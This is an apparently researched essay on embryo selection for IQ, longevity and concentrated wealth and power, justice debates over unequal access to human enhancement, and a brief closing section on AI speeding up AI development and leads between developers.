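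Having more embryos soon stops helping much. By this formula, choosing from 1,000 embryos would give only 2.1 times the gain of choosing from ten. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019) uses a rougher approximation and puts the ratio at 1.7. A typical IVF cycle yields about five viable embryos, which would cut the gain in the example to 4 points. Women who can afford several cycles are often older, and the share of embryos with the wrong number of chromosomes rises from 35% at age 35 to 60% at age 40.

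### How large is the gain?

In an early and influential paper, *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated that choosing the best of ten embryos could add an average of 11.5 IQ points. They still expected the effects on society over the next 50 years to be significant but probably not drastic. The 11.5-point figure assumes a genetic score with an *R*² of 0.5, far higher than that of any score then or now.

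Karavani and colleagues used the genetic scores available in 2019. Their score for IQ explained only 4.3% of the variation (*R*² = 0.043) in a group of young Greek men. They simulated embryos from pairs of real people's genomes and found an average gain of about 3 IQ points when selecting from ten embryos and 2.5 when selecting from five.

They also showed how uncertain the result is for any one child. In 28 large families with grown-up children, the child with the highest score for height was the tallest in only seven, and in five the top scorer was shorter than the family average. Height is much easier to predict than IQ. Even if an IQ score reached an *R*² of 0.15, average parents who chose the best of ten embryos could expect a child with an IQ anywhere from 88 to 125, and the child would have about a one in four chance of being below average.

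Scores have improved since then. One commercial score predicts about 16% of the variance in a short reasoning test among unrelated British people. Parents could read too much into that figure, because people with high scores also tend to have parents who help them in other ways. Comparing siblings, who grow up in the same family, removes most of this problem, and the score kept 88% of its predictive strength in 4,642 sibling pairs. That implies a gain of nearly 6 points on the test from selecting among ten embryos.

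The score's developers argue that a test lasting a few minutes measures intelligence poorly and so understates the true gain. Correcting for this raises the estimate to about 7 points. But the developers keep their exact method secret, so outsiders can't rebuild the score to check its accuracy.

Their results are close to those of a strong critic. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* calculates that using the best possible score of this kind to choose among ten embryos would gain about 6 IQ points. The two sides still disagree, mostly about the correction for the short test and whether a gain of this size matters. The critic points out that a person's results on two IQ tests taken a month apart differ by 8 points on average.

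The effect on income seems even smaller. Among the British siblings, a score one standard deviation higher went with a household income only 0.10 standard deviations higher. The best of ten embryos scores about 1.1 standard deviations above average. If these siblings are a good guide, selecting that embryo would move a child from a median income to about the 55th percentile. A rich family can raise a child's income far more by leaving the child money.

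### What companies sold in 2025 and 2026

Porneso lists four American companies that score embryos: Genomic Prediction, Orchid, Nucleus Genomics and Herasight. Companies had long predicted only disease, but in the summer of 2025, according to *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, Nucleus began to offer predictions of IQ, height, eye colour and handedness, using data that parents could forward from Genomic Prediction. Herasight followed about a month later with an IQ score, and selecting embryos by it was supposed to add 6 to 9 points.

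Nucleus charged $5,999, according to Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby*. Herasight's service appears to cost about four times as much, judging by the title of a radio episode about it, *The $25,000 Embryo Audit* (2026). Parents also have to pay for IVF, which usually costs more than $10,000 a cycle in the United States. By December 2026, Nucleus was screening embryos for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and predicting traits, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* (2026).

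Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* (2026) reported that in November 2026 Nucleus was advertising a much larger difference, 14.3 IQ points among ten embryos. This appears to be the gap between the highest and lowest scores. If so, the gain over a random embryo is about 7 points, because a random embryo would on average score midway between the two. Even that gain would require an *R*² of about 0.19.

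The companies have more evidence for their disease scores than critics sometimes suggest. Herasight's *Building Better Scores For Embryo Screening* describes within-family tests of scores for 17 diseases. Cordogan, Starr and colleagues (2025) tested nine more scores in *Within- and Between-Family Validation of Nine Polygenic Risk Scores*. Nucleus's chief executive co-wrote that paper, so it is not independent evidence. Porneso, who doubts much of the marketing, accepts that a strong score could reduce the risk of type 2 diabetes by up to 15%.

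All these tests used people who had not been selected as embryos. Nobody can yet check predictions of selected children's adult intelligence, because the first children chosen for IQ through these services are still babies. *Foretelling the Future*, a 2025 review, called the technology experimental and noted that most of the data came from models. In December 2025 the American Society for Reproductive Medicine said the evidence did not support the accuracy, safety or clinical value of polygenic screening.

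Many parents would get less than the advertised gain in IQ. Most of the DNA data come from people of European ancestry, and predictions for others are less accurate. When the developers of the commercial score tested it on American children, its effect was only two-thirds as large for African Americans as for white Americans. Parents who care about several traits also gain less in each. Karavani and colleagues show that selecting equally for four unrelated traits halves the gain in each one. *How Much Can Embryo Selection Increase IQ?*, an interview with Herasight's Jonathan Anomaly, covers why most parents don't simply choose the embryo with the highest predicted IQ.

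Selection can also have unwanted effects, because many variants influence several traits. Karavani and colleagues warned that choosing for IQ could raise the risk of autism and anorexia. The developers of the commercial score found no sign that higher scores were linked to more autistic symptoms in American children, but they didn't rule out every such effect.

Access depends on law as well as money. In 2019, according to Karavani and colleagues, much of Europe allowed genetic testing of embryos only for serious medical conditions, and China did not permit selection for traits. The United States had no such rule. A wealthy couple can avoid a national ban by travelling abroad, which a poorer couple often can't afford.

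### Does the gain build up over generations?

A selected child passes on only half of his or her genes, so if the other parent has no genetic advantage, their children inherit half of the selected parent's advantage on average. The advantage in later generations depends on whether the family selects again and whom its members marry. The table shows the expected genetic advantage over an unselected family, assuming that each round of selection adds 7 IQ points.

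| Generation | Selects once, marries outside | Selects every time, marries outside | Selects every time, marries equally selected partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 10.5 | 14 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 12.3 | 21 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 13.1 | 28 |

In the middle column, the advantage can never exceed 14 points, because marrying outside the group halves the family's accumulated advantage in each generation. Only the last column shows a steadily growing lead, which requires a group of families who all keep selecting embryos and marry only one another. With 30 years between generations, the fourth generation would be born 90 years after the first.

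Wealthy and educated people tend to marry each other, so part of this separation could happen without anyone planning it. But few social groups marry only among themselves for a century, which is one reason the last column is too high. Another is that when parents are genetically similar for a trait, their embryos differ less, which leaves less to select from. Scores also go out of date. Porneso notes that genetic effects measured on women's education in the sixteenth century would be useless for predicting it today. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts* raises the possibility that some variants that help a child's intelligence have the opposite effect when the child becomes a parent. The evidence for this may come from flaws in the studies, but it is another reason to distrust simply adding up gains over several generations.

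Later buyers would also get better scores. If *R*² doubles from 0.20 to 0.40 over the next 30 years, the gain from choosing among ten embryos would rise from about 7 points to 10. A family that first buys in 2056 would get 10 points. A family that bought in 2026, whose child married someone from a family that hadn't, would get 10 points by buying again, plus the 3.5 it inherited. That 3.5-point lead would halve with each further marriage to a newcomer. Nobody can upgrade the child born in 2026, who may have to compete with slightly younger people whose parents used a better score.

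In the simple model of a lead, repeated embryo selection acts as reinvestment, and marriage spreads the gain to other families. Patents and export controls cannot stop this spread. A lasting genetic elite would need exclusive access to the technology for several generations, or strict limits on whom its members married.

Parents may feel pressure to buy embryo selection even if the advantage is temporary. *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?* (Fechtel, 2026) criticises companies such as Herasight for pressing parents to help their children compete from the first moments of life. A place at a selective university is a positional good, so if every applicant gained 7 IQ points, the same number would be turned away. But higher intelligence can also benefit other people, for instance when a scientist makes a discovery.

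### Selection without waiting for children to grow up

Laboratory-grown eggs and sperm could make embryo selection much more powerful. Scientists would make them from ordinary body cells, so a couple could have hundreds of embryos without repeated operations. Anomaly considers this a priority, according to SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*. More embryos alone would help only modestly, raising a gain of 7 points with ten embryos to about 11 with 100.

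A much larger gain could come from repeating the process before anyone is born. In iterated embryo selection, scientists would choose the best embryos, make eggs and sperm from their stem cells, combine these into new embryos and select again. According to *iterated embryo selection*, an entry in an online reference work, this could theoretically raise a trait by several standard deviations in much less than one human generation. The main technical obstacle is making eggs and sperm from embryonic stem cells. Shulman and Bostrom thought that doing so could make the effects of embryo selection very large rather than modest.

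If each round added 7 points, five rounds would add 35. A few families with exclusive access could then gain in one generation what would take more than a century of ordinary selection. That total is speculative, because researchers measured the variants' effects in ordinary people, and nobody knows whether those effects would still add up in embryos with extremely unusual combinations of variants. A mistake in the score would also grow with every round.

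Children born from selected embryos would still need about 20 years to grow up. A child selected in 2026 will turn 25 in 2051. At the current pace of AI progress, machines may by then do much of the work in which a few extra IQ points help, and owning those machines would be worth more than being slightly better at the work.

### Death and large fortunes

Longer life could affect power more directly because it would let people keep what they already have. At a real return of 5% a year, a fortune grows 4.3 times in 30 years and 19 times in 60. Today the owner usually dies before much of the growth in the second 30 years happens. Heirs then divide the money, governments may tax it, and some heirs spend it or invest it badly.

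Suppose someone has $1 billion, earns about 5% a year on it, spends nothing and lives for another 60 years. At the end she has almost $19 billion. If she instead dies after 30 years and leaves everything to two children, who each die 30 years later and leave their share to two children of their own, each of her four grandchildren gets $4.7 billion. The family is just as rich, but no member controls more than a quarter of the money. With a 40% tax at each death, each grandchild gets only $1.7 billion.

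A fortune's share of total wealth matters more for power than its size in dollars. If total wealth grows at 3% a year, a fortune growing at 5% multiplies its share by 3.2 in 60 years. If the owner spends or gives away 2% of it each year, the share hardly changes. A drug that added only ten years of life would also have a limited effect, since a fortune growing at 5% a year grows by 63% in that time.

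Companies, foundations and family trusts already preserve wealth beyond one lifetime, so longer life would add less to dynastic wealth than one would expect from the growth figures. It would do more to change who makes the decisions. A founder could keep a controlling stake in an AI company for 100 years without having to hand it to heirs, who might sell it or disagree with one another.

### Death and rulers

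Death also limits how long one person can rule, and some rulers have shown interest in postponing it. In September 2025, an open microphone in Beijing picked up Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping, both in their seventies, discussing organ transplants and the possibility of people living to 150.

Evidence suggests that a ruler's natural death seldom ends the regime. The political scientists Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz studied 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014, and found that the regime survived in 92% of cases. The people around an old dictator can usually see his death coming, and they have strong reasons to agree on a successor so that they can keep their positions.

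Assassinations seem to have a larger effect. The economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken compared successful attempts on national leaders with failed ones, since the outcome often depends on chance. A move to democracy was 13 percentage points more likely after an autocrat was assassinated than after a failed attempt. A sudden killing gives the elite no time to prepare, so this figure probably overstates the effect of a death from old age.

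Counting how many regimes survive a ruler's death misses much of what changes. The Communist Party kept power in the Soviet Union after Stalin died in 1953, but his successors freed many prisoners. China's party also survived Mao's death in 1976, and two years later it began the reforms that made the country far richer. In Spain, Franco's death in 1975 led to free elections within two years. If these men had stayed healthy for another 50 years, at least some of those changes would probably have come much later.

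Slower ageing would most help a ruler who had already removed every other threat to their power. It would not protect them from a coup, a revolt, defeat in war or a term limit that other people could enforce. The AI-run police and army that Forethought describes could remove many of these threats, so the two technologies together would be far more dangerous than longer life alone.

### Would the rich keep the best enhancements?

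In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2017), the economists Korinek and Stiglitz argue that enhancement could greatly increase inequality unless governments act early. Human intelligence varies within a fairly narrow range, but if people could buy more of it, the richest might become orders of magnitude more productive than everyone else. They would also have to keep buying, because other rich people could otherwise overtake them.

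People who could not afford the latest enhancements would depend on those that had entered the public domain. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that faster innovation would widen the gap between the latest version and the free one. If the free version is always 20 years old, the length of a patent, the latest version is 1.5 times as good when the technology improves by 2% a year and 6.7 times as good when it improves by 10% a year. They suggest that the enhanced could eventually become so different that they were in effect a separate species.

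Korinek and Stiglitz's argument applies best to an enhancement that adults can upgrade repeatedly and that has no natural limit. It applies poorly to embryo selection, which works only once per person. They expect societies to differ over enhancement as they do over healthcare, which some countries treat as a right and others allocate more by ability to pay. The separation they describe therefore depends on political choices as well as technology.

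The usual reply is that a successful longevity drug would become cheap, as HIV drugs and statins did. Almost every adult would want it, so manufacturers would have a strong reason to copy it. Governments would also have reasons to pay for it, because people who aged more slowly could work longer and might need less care. This reply is persuasive for a pill but weaker for treatments that require repeated surgery or cells grown separately for each patient, since those would remain expensive after the patents expired.

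Even a fairly short delay could matter for the old. If the rich got an effective drug 15 years before everyone else, many poorer people in their eighties would die waiting, while rich people of the same age would survive and keep their fortunes. Lowering the price to a few dollars would solve the inequality in lifespan, but it would not replace the turnover in power that death now provides, because a dictator would live longer along with his subjects. Term limits and regular taxes on very large fortunes could replace some of that turnover, if a country adopted them before its most powerful people had centuries to resist.

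### Longevity drugs and brain implants in 2026

Nobody has yet shown that a drug slows ageing in people, but AI has helped design drugs for particular diseases, including some that become more common with age. Insilico Medicine used AI to develop rentosertib to treat a deadly scarring of the lungs. In a trial of 71 patients published in 2025, lung capacity rose slightly over 12 weeks in the group on the highest dose and fell in the placebo group. The result is promising for treating the disease, but the trial was small and did not test whether patients lived longer.

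More ambitious work is still at the laboratory stage. In 2025 OpenAI and Retro Biosciences reported that an AI model had redesigned proteins that turn adult cells back into stem cells. The new versions produced some signs of this change more than 50 times as strongly as the originals. Researchers hope that a partial version of the process could make old tissue work like young tissue. Turning it into a safe treatment is much harder, because cells that change too far can form tumours.

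AI can design candidate drugs faster than anyone can test them. To show directly that a treatment extends life, researchers have to follow people until enough of them die, which could take a decade or more in healthy adults. A reliable biological measure of ageing would shorten trials, but regulators would first need evidence that the measure predicts longer life. Early users might therefore pay for years of treatment that does nothing or harms them.

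Brain implants have reached only a small number of patients. Elon Musk's company Neuralink had about 20 people in its trials by early 2026. Its implant let the first users, who had severe paralysis, move a cursor or play games by thinking. In 2023, researchers at Stanford University used a different implant to turn one woman's attempted speech into text at 62 words a minute, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation.

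These devices restore part of an ability their users have lost. They don't yet make anyone more capable than a healthy person, who can give a phone or computer instructions faster and without brain surgery. A future implant that connected people directly to AI would come closer to what Korinek and Stiglitz describe, because a company could improve the AI model without replacing the device. The user would depend on that company for updates and continued service, as a business that rents a frontier model does now. Unlike the business, the user would need another operation to switch to a competitor's implant.

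## The debate on justice when the rich are enhanced first

Today's enhancements are weak or unproven, but philosophers have long debated what would happen if much stronger enhancements reached the rich first. Many fear a hereditary upper class that really is more capable than everyone else. For such a class to last, the best enhancements would have to improve faster than older ones became cheap, and enhanced people would have to turn their abilities into control over others. Serious injustice could come much sooner, because even a temporary gap can shut people out of politics or work.

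### The argument for a lasting division

The usual argument has four premises.

1. Enhancements will be expensive at first.
2. Rich people will buy them, and most other people won't be able to.
3. Enhanced people will use their abilities to gain more money, better positions and further enhancements.
4. They will do this, and pass the gains to their children, faster than the technology spreads to everyone else.

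If all four are true, society divides into an enhanced class and everyone else, and the division lasts. Anyone who calls this division unjust also has to explain what is wrong with it, since people accept many inequalities as fair.

In *Remaking Eden* (1997), the molecular biologist Lee Silver imagined an extreme case, the United States in 2350, where about a tenth of the population carries added genes and runs the economy and the media, while most other people do low-paid work. In his scenario, the two groups eventually become separate species. *The biotechnology culture clash* (2006), a hostile commentary from the campaign group GM Watch, calls Silver's upper group a "genetic aristocracy".

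A split into separate species is the least likely part of this story, because the two groups would have to avoid having children together for a very long time. But an upper class can last without a biological barrier. Hereditary nobles were born no more capable than their subjects, yet they ruled much of Europe for centuries because they had land, armies and laws that favoured them. The third and fourth premises therefore matter more than the genetics.

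### Would the best enhancements stay expensive?

New technologies usually cost a lot at first, but the price often falls, as it did for HIV drugs and statins. *Justice in the Diffusion of Innovation* (Buchanan, Cole and Keohane, 2009) gives older examples of enhancements that spread widely. One is literacy, an extremely valuable enhancement of the mind that governments have spent heavily to teach to everyone. Cheap calculators help people who are bad at arithmetic more than people who are good at it. Some drugs that improve thinking also work best in less able people, so a cheap one could narrow the gap in ability.

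A falling price helps less if a better version has already replaced the cheap one. In *Enhancement and Obsolescence*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2015) compares enhancements to phones and cameras, where the price of any given feature usually falls but the newest model costs about as much as earlier models did when they were new. A person who spends all her savings on the best enhancement may never again be able to afford the best one available.

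Whether the gap between rich and poor closes depends on how quickly each version of an enhancement becomes cheap and how often a better one appears. Suppose each version takes ten years to become cheap. If a better version appears every 20 years, rich and poor have the same one half of the time, but if one appears every five years, the poor are always two versions behind. Faster progress therefore widens the gap, as Korinek and Stiglitz also found.

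The first two premises are thus plausible for whichever version is newest, but much less plausible for any particular version. They lead to a lasting division only if progress continues and being a version or two behind matters.

### A proposed institution to speed up diffusion

Buchanan, Cole and Keohane want governments to intervene when a valuable innovation spreads so slowly that it worsens a serious injustice or fails to relieve one that it could. They propose a Global Institute for Justice in Innovation, which countries would create by treaty. It would offer prizes and grants, but its main power would be to authorise compulsory licences like those some countries issued for HIV drugs.

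The institute would first put a slowly spreading product on a watchlist and warn the producer privately. If nothing improved, it would issue a public warning and then begin authorising a licence, with perhaps 45 to 60 days for comments. The producer could still avoid a licence by lowering its price. Each licence would cover particular countries for between one and about ten years, and the patent holder would keep its rights everywhere else. Governments could decide whether to use the authorisation.

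The institute would pay patent holders a "fair price" from its own funds. Buchanan, Cole and Keohane reject paying nothing, because companies would then avoid developing products for poor people, since those products would be the most likely to be subject to compulsory licences. They also reject paying the full monopoly price, because that would use public money to reward the behaviour the institute was trying to stop. They expect the fair price to exceed the usual 2% to 5% royalty for compulsory licences.

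An assembly would vote on each licence. One possible design has 32 members, eight each from rich countries, developing countries, non-governmental organisations and companies that hold patents. Immediate action would need a supermajority overall and a majority in three of the four groups. So even if all 16 representatives of developing countries and non-governmental organisations voted in favour, they would also need at least five of the eight rich countries or five of the eight companies. After a delay of about a year, the assembly could relax this rule.

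The plan addresses a weakness of ordinary compulsory licences, which is that a poor country issuing one alone risks retaliation from the patent holder or its government. The treaty would make it an offence to threaten to withdraw aid or products from a country for using an authorised licence, with published lists of offenders and rising penalties. Companies would also get protection, because an arbitrary licence would be harder to defend if the institute had rejected it.

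Buchanan, Cole and Keohane compare their plan with one by the philosopher Thomas Pogge, under which drug companies could give up their patent rights in return for payments based on how much disease their drugs prevented. Companies would accept only if they trusted governments to keep paying for many years, and governments have a poor record of keeping such promises. In 1970 a United Nations resolution called on rich countries to give 0.7% of national product in aid by the middle of the decade. Thirty-seven years later, only five small European countries exceeded that level. Their proposed institute would also need large pledges of money, but it would rarely have to spend it if the threat of a licence were enough to bring prices down.

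That argument depends on rich countries joining, and governments have not created the institute. Licensing would also work best for a pill that a rival could easily copy. It would do little for a treatment that is expensive because it takes a surgeon several hours, or because the developer has kept part of the method secret. Buchanan, Cole and Keohane allow extra payments for secret information, but a company could still refuse to sell it. The procedure is also slow. A delay of a year or two would have been much better than the decade or so that HIV drugs took to reach most patients in poor countries, but if a better enhancement appeared every year, the licensed one might be out of date by the time it arrived.

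### Positional goods and benefits to other people

The third premise, that enhanced people will use their gains to get further gains, is more troubling if other people lose as a result. They do lose when the gains are in positional goods, because the value of such a good to each person depends on how much they have compared with others. *More on Positional Goods* (Brighouse 2004) summarises a paper by the philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift on what these goods mean for fair distribution.

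Suppose 100 equally able students apply for ten scholarships, so each has a 10% chance. Twenty of them are rich and buy a $10,000 enhancement that makes them three times as likely to win as the others. Each rich student's chance rises to 21.4%, and each other student's falls to 7.1%. As a group, the rich students can now expect to win 4.3 scholarships instead of 2. If the other 80 students then buy the enhancement too, everyone's chance returns to 10%, but the students have spent $1 million in total.

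Nobody forced the other 80 to buy it, but each had to spend $10,000 to get back the chance they started with. *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* (Douglas, 2015) describes this pressure as a soft form of coercion.

Some philosophers see nothing wrong with inequality as such and care only about how well off each person is. Freiman argues in *Priority and Position* that even they have a reason to equalise positional goods. In the scholarship contest, the unenhanced students are worse off in absolute terms because others have improved, so one can object without valuing equality for its own sake.

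Other gains from enhancement could help everyone. Buchanan argues that more capable people would be more productive, which could lower prices, speed up science and help with threats such as pandemics. Suppose one of the 20 enhanced students later invents a battery that saves every household $200 a year, or $2,000 over ten years. If a scholarship is worth $50,000, an unenhanced student's lower chance of winning cost her about $1,430 on average, so she ends up financially better off than if nobody had been enhanced.

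Sparrow notes that most enhancements would have both effects at once. Better memory would be useful to someone alone on a desert island, and it would help people outscore others in examinations. The two effects can also fall on different people. The battery helps every household a little, while a student who narrowly lost a scholarship may lose her career. Unenhanced people could even grow richer while losing their say in how society is run, if scholarship winners go on to become most of the judges, ministers and company directors.

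The third premise is therefore most convincing for positional gains that lead to powerful jobs. Better eyesight or freedom from back pain would greatly improve a rich person's life without making it much easier to get the next enhancement.

### What would be wrong with the gap?

The most common complaint is that enhancement makes competition unfair, but this advantage is hard to distinguish from the ones rich parents already buy with tutors and private schools. Enhancement could also make some contests fairer. Douglas imagines a student, Jane, who can't afford the latest textbook but can get a drug that improves her thinking. If she takes it, her classmates face a stronger competitor, but they already had an unfair advantage over her. Who gets an enhancement matters more for fairness than whether it is biological. If mainly rich students get it, as the first two premises predict, it adds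 to the advantages they already have.

Domination is a more serious objection. Buchanan, Cole and Keohane point out that people can suffer political injustice without being poor. American women had no constitutional right to vote until 1920, which was unjust to rich women as well as poor ones. An innovation that gave a few people far more influence over national politics would be unjust in the same way, even if everyone's income rose.

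People can also lose access to the institutions they share with others. Buchanan, Cole and Keohane imagine that most people acquire enhanced abilities to think, communicate and coordinate, and begin to work together in new and extremely productive ways. People without the enhancements can take part only minimally or not at all. They become disabled even though their own abilities haven't changed. American law requires courthouses to have ramps for people in wheelchairs, and treats this access as a right rather than charity. By the same reasoning, the unenhanced would have a claim of justice to be included.

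*From Chance to Choice* (2000), by Buchanan, Dan Brock, Norman Daniels and Daniel Wikler, uses the term "dominant cooperative framework" for the main set of institutions through which people cooperate. It treats the choice of framework as a matter of justice because the framework determines who counts as able to take part. But people who could manage a more demanding framework also lose something if everyone has to use a simple one. Sparrow gives the example of adults who can't enjoy a game of bridge if they have to include a small child. Leaving a child out of a card game does little harm, but it would be much harder to justify leaving adults out of the labour market or the courts because the rules had become too complicated for them.

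Domination would probably become a threat earlier than exclusion. A small group could dominate while few others had the enhancement. Exclusion becomes more likely once most people have it, because employers and governments then have less reason to accommodate those who don't. Someone without a smartphone had little trouble in 2008 but may struggle to park a car today. Faster diffusion therefore reduces the risk of domination but makes life harder for the last people to get the enhancement.

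#### Could the enhanced take away other people's rights?

Wikler takes the argument about exclusion further in a chapter that the economist Robin Hanson quotes at length in his blog post *Future Incompetence*. Someone with a mild intellectual disability may manage well on some farms but become incompetent after moving to a city, because the more able majority has arranged the city to suit itself. Humane governments then limit that person's rights, for instance over money, to protect them from serious harm. If an enhanced majority rearranged society to suit itself, people of normal intelligence could become incompetent in the same way. Wikler concludes that the enhanced would then be entitled to limit everyone else's rights to protect the unenhanced from harm.

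Suppose an ordinary rental contract had 2,000 interacting clauses, which enhanced people could understand at a glance. An unenhanced tenant might sign away her savings without realising it. A court could appoint a guardian to sign for her, for the same reasons that courts appoint guardians now. Hanson considers this a good test for anyone who thinks that superior minds may run other people's lives, because it asks whether they would accept the same treatment from their enhanced successors.

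Gentzel (2023), in *Protecting civil liberties in a cognitively enhanced future*, replies that classical liberalism lets competent people restrict the liberties of the incompetent, but gives the enhanced no such authority over people of normal ability. The reply works if competence is a fixed level that normal adults have already reached. Wikler's farm and city example suggests that the level required depends on people's surroundings. But the enhanced majority would have chosen those surroundings. If it could easily write shorter contracts, it could not justify writing ones that people of normal ability can't understand and then appointing guardians for them.

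Wikler's argument concerns civic rights, but some philosophers have a deeper worry that enhanced beings might matter more morally than ordinary people. Buchanan argued in 2009 that this is unlikely, because everyone with the capacities that make someone a person has the same moral status, just as a brilliant person today has no greater right to life than a dull one. But many people think that persons have a higher status than dogs because of their greater capacities. If so, beings whose capacities exceeded ours by as much as ours exceed a dog's could claim a higher status on the same grounds. The philosopher Nicholas Agar thinks radically enhanced beings would have a higher status than ours, while Jesse Gray, of Colorado State University, argues that they would have a lower one.

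Equal moral status would not protect the unenhanced from losing political power. Children have full moral status and still can't vote. Douglas points out that if adults may exclude children from political institutions because they are too complex for children, much more capable beings might claim the right to exclude ordinary adults for the same reason. The danger to civic rights is also closer than the danger to moral status, since it requires only a society too complex for many unenhanced people but manageable for most enhanced people.

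### Each enhanced generation is soon outdated

Sparrow raises a different problem, which affects the enhanced themselves. Embryo selection, like any enhancement made to an embryo, can be done only once per person. Brain implants may have the same limit if they work well only when fitted in early childhood, while the brain is still adapting. If the technology improves quickly, younger people will soon outperform everyone who had the earlier version.

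The table shows an invented case in which the best enhancement adds 10 points to some measure of ability in 2040 and improves by 2 points a year. Rich parents buy the best version, and everyone else gets it ten years later.

| Year of birth | Child of rich parents | Child of other parents |
|---|---|---|
| 2040 | 10 points | 0 points |
| 2050 | 30 points | 10 points |
| 2060 | 50 points | 30 points |

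A rich child born in 2040 is no better than an ordinary child born in 2050, and at 40 she competes with ordinary 20-year-olds who are 20 points ahead of her. Sparrow thinks the period when people are at their best relative to others, now perhaps 20 or 30 years, could shrink to two or three years in their early twenties. They would have to work furiously during that time to prepare for a long decline, and a longer life would mean more years of being outdated. Employers would prefer each new cohort, and the date of someone's enhancement would become a new source of inequality, alongside class, sex and race.

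In *Yesterday's Child* (2019), Sparrow adds that obsolescence could change how people see one another. Products become obsolete when better ones replace them, so parents and employers might start to think of people as products too. He admits that this is speculation and that people adapt well to circumstances they can't change.

Obsolescence weakens the argument that enhancement would create a permanent upper class, because nobody's enhancement would keep her ahead for life. The first buyers therefore could not rely on it to hold on to power. But the table shows that rich children stay 20 points ahead of other children of the same age from 2050 onwards. As its older members' enhancements became outdated, a rich family could regain its advantage by enhancing each new child, provided it could afford to keep buying. The outdated parents could also keep their companies and political connections,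 which don't depend on superior intelligence. Sparrow's argument therefore gives reason to expect more insecurity for individuals, but not much more equality between families.

Sparrow's critics attack his assumption of rapid progress. Bioethics Today's *Rational Freedom and Six Mistakes of a Bioconservative* calls it speculation and notes that Schaefer, who replied to Sparrow in *Towards Realism about Genetic Enhancement* (2019), also challenges it. Sparrow doubts the assumption himself, but adopts it because enthusiasts need it to make enhancement seem close enough to be worth debating. He agrees that slow progress would cause little more trouble than ordinary ageing does.

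The critics seem right about embryos in the near future. Researchers have to wait about 20 years to see how an enhanced child turns out as an adult, so reliable yearly improvements are difficult. Predictions can improve faster, as they have for embryo selection, but parents would then buy each new version before anyone knew how well the last one had worked.

### Prohibition, subsidy and universal provision

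Sparrow thinks a ban could be reasonable for enhancements that people can't update and whose harm to those left behind outweighs their direct benefits. Each parent has a reason to buy an enhancement, since an unenhanced child would fall behind, but all parents might prefer that nobody could buy one. Voluntary restraint would fail because each parent would worry that others were cheating, so the decision has to be collective.

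Buchanan, Cole and Keohane oppose prohibition for two reasons. Nobody can reliably predict whether an innovation will increase or reduce injustice, so a ban could stop one that would have helped the poor. Research banned in one country also tends to move to another, as happened with gene therapy and embryonic stem cells, and they don't expect an effective worldwide ban in the foreseeable future.

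A national ban on an enhancement favours people who can afford to travel, as bans on embryo selection do, and it also stops the price from falling at home. Suppose the enhancement costs $20,000 abroad, plus $10,000 for travel. Ten years later the treatment may cost only $1,000, but a poor family in the country with the ban would still have to find $11,000 and risk prosecution.

This objection is only partly right, because a ban would also reduce the number of people who get the enhancement. In the scholarship contest, if a ban left only two students able to get it abroad, instead of 20 having it, those two would each have a 28.8% chance of winning, which is more than the rich students had without a ban. The other 98 would each have a 9.6% chance, compared with 7.1% for students without the enhancement before the ban. That trade-off may be worthwhile for a scholarship, but if the prize is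 control of a government, two people with an exclusive advantage could be worse than 20.

Some opponents of enhancement would ban it on the precautionary principle that no benefit can justify a serious risk. Douglas replies that refusing enhancement also carries serious risks, such as failing to solve climate change in time. The principle would therefore forbid both choices, so it can't help anyone decide between them. He suggests that governments could allow enhancement in general and restrict particular kinds that harm others.

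Subsidies work well for enhancements that mainly benefit the user or the public. If a treatment strengthens the immune system, helping a poor family buy it makes them healthier and may protect their neighbours from infection. For a positional good, a subsidy only restores people's relative positions. In the scholarship contest, a government would have to spend $800,000 on the other 80 students to return everyone to the 10% chance they had before. Only the company selling the enhancement is certain to gain from this, though it is fairer than leaving those students behind.

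Universal provision does the most to prevent exclusion, because nobody has to depend on an employer or a charity. Sparrow objects that it would cost an enormous amount if the technology kept improving. A country with a million births a year could give every newborn a $20,000 enhancement for $20 billion a year. If adults could also update theirs, giving a population of 80 million a new version every five years would cost $320 billion a year. The state could save money by staying one version behind, but the rich would then keep a small lead. Douglas mentions the risk that governments might be tempted to make enhancement compulsory to raise productivity, which was part of their reason for making primary education compulsory.

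The best remedy therefore depends on the enhancement. Universal provision makes sense for one that is cheap, safe and useful regardless of whether other people have it. An international ban would be hard to enforce, but it is easier to defend for an enhancement that mainly gives people an advantage over others and can't be updated. For expensive treatments that do a lot of good, compulsory licences and subsidies could shorten the wait for everyone else.

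None of these remedies would help people born too early for an enhancement that works only on embryos. Those people would need measures to protect them from the effects of the gap, such as limits on political spending, secure voting rights, and contracts and public services simple enough for an unenhanced adult to use. Like the courthouse ramp, these measures would let people take part with the abilities they already have.

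## AI that improves AI: whether a leading company or country could pull away

An advantage in AI could compound within months, because a developer can use a new model to help build its successor as soon as training ends. This already happens to some extent, as AI seems to have sped up progress at one leading developer by a factor of somewhat less than two. Nobody knows whether the effect will keep growing. Even if it does, a leading company or country would have to stop others from copying its technology to leave them behind, which would take a deliberate and costly effort.

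### How an internal model speeds up the next one

Developing a model involves writing code, preparing training data, running experiments and deciding what to try next. A developer's newest internal model can do part of this work. If it speeds up the work, the next model arrives sooner and may speed it up further. In the extreme version, called recursive self-improvement, AI systems build better AI systems with little human help.

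Faster research doesn't guarantee faster progress, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Suppose a developer takes six months to produce its first new generation of AI, and each generation makes the developer's research 1.5 times as fast. If every generation takes the same amount of work, the intervals are 6, 4, 2.7 and 1.8 months, and the fourth generation arrives after 14.4 months instead of 24. If each takes 1.5 times as much work as the one before, the two effects cancel and a new generation still arrives every six months. If each takes twice as much work as the one before, progress slows even though research keeps getting faster.

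Now suppose the amount of work stays the same, and a rival starts six months later and follows the same path. When the leader finishes its first generation, it is one generation ahead. After 14.4 months, the leader has finished four generations and the rival has finished one. The rival is still six months behind, but six months now amounts to three generations of progress.

### What a lead in months is worth

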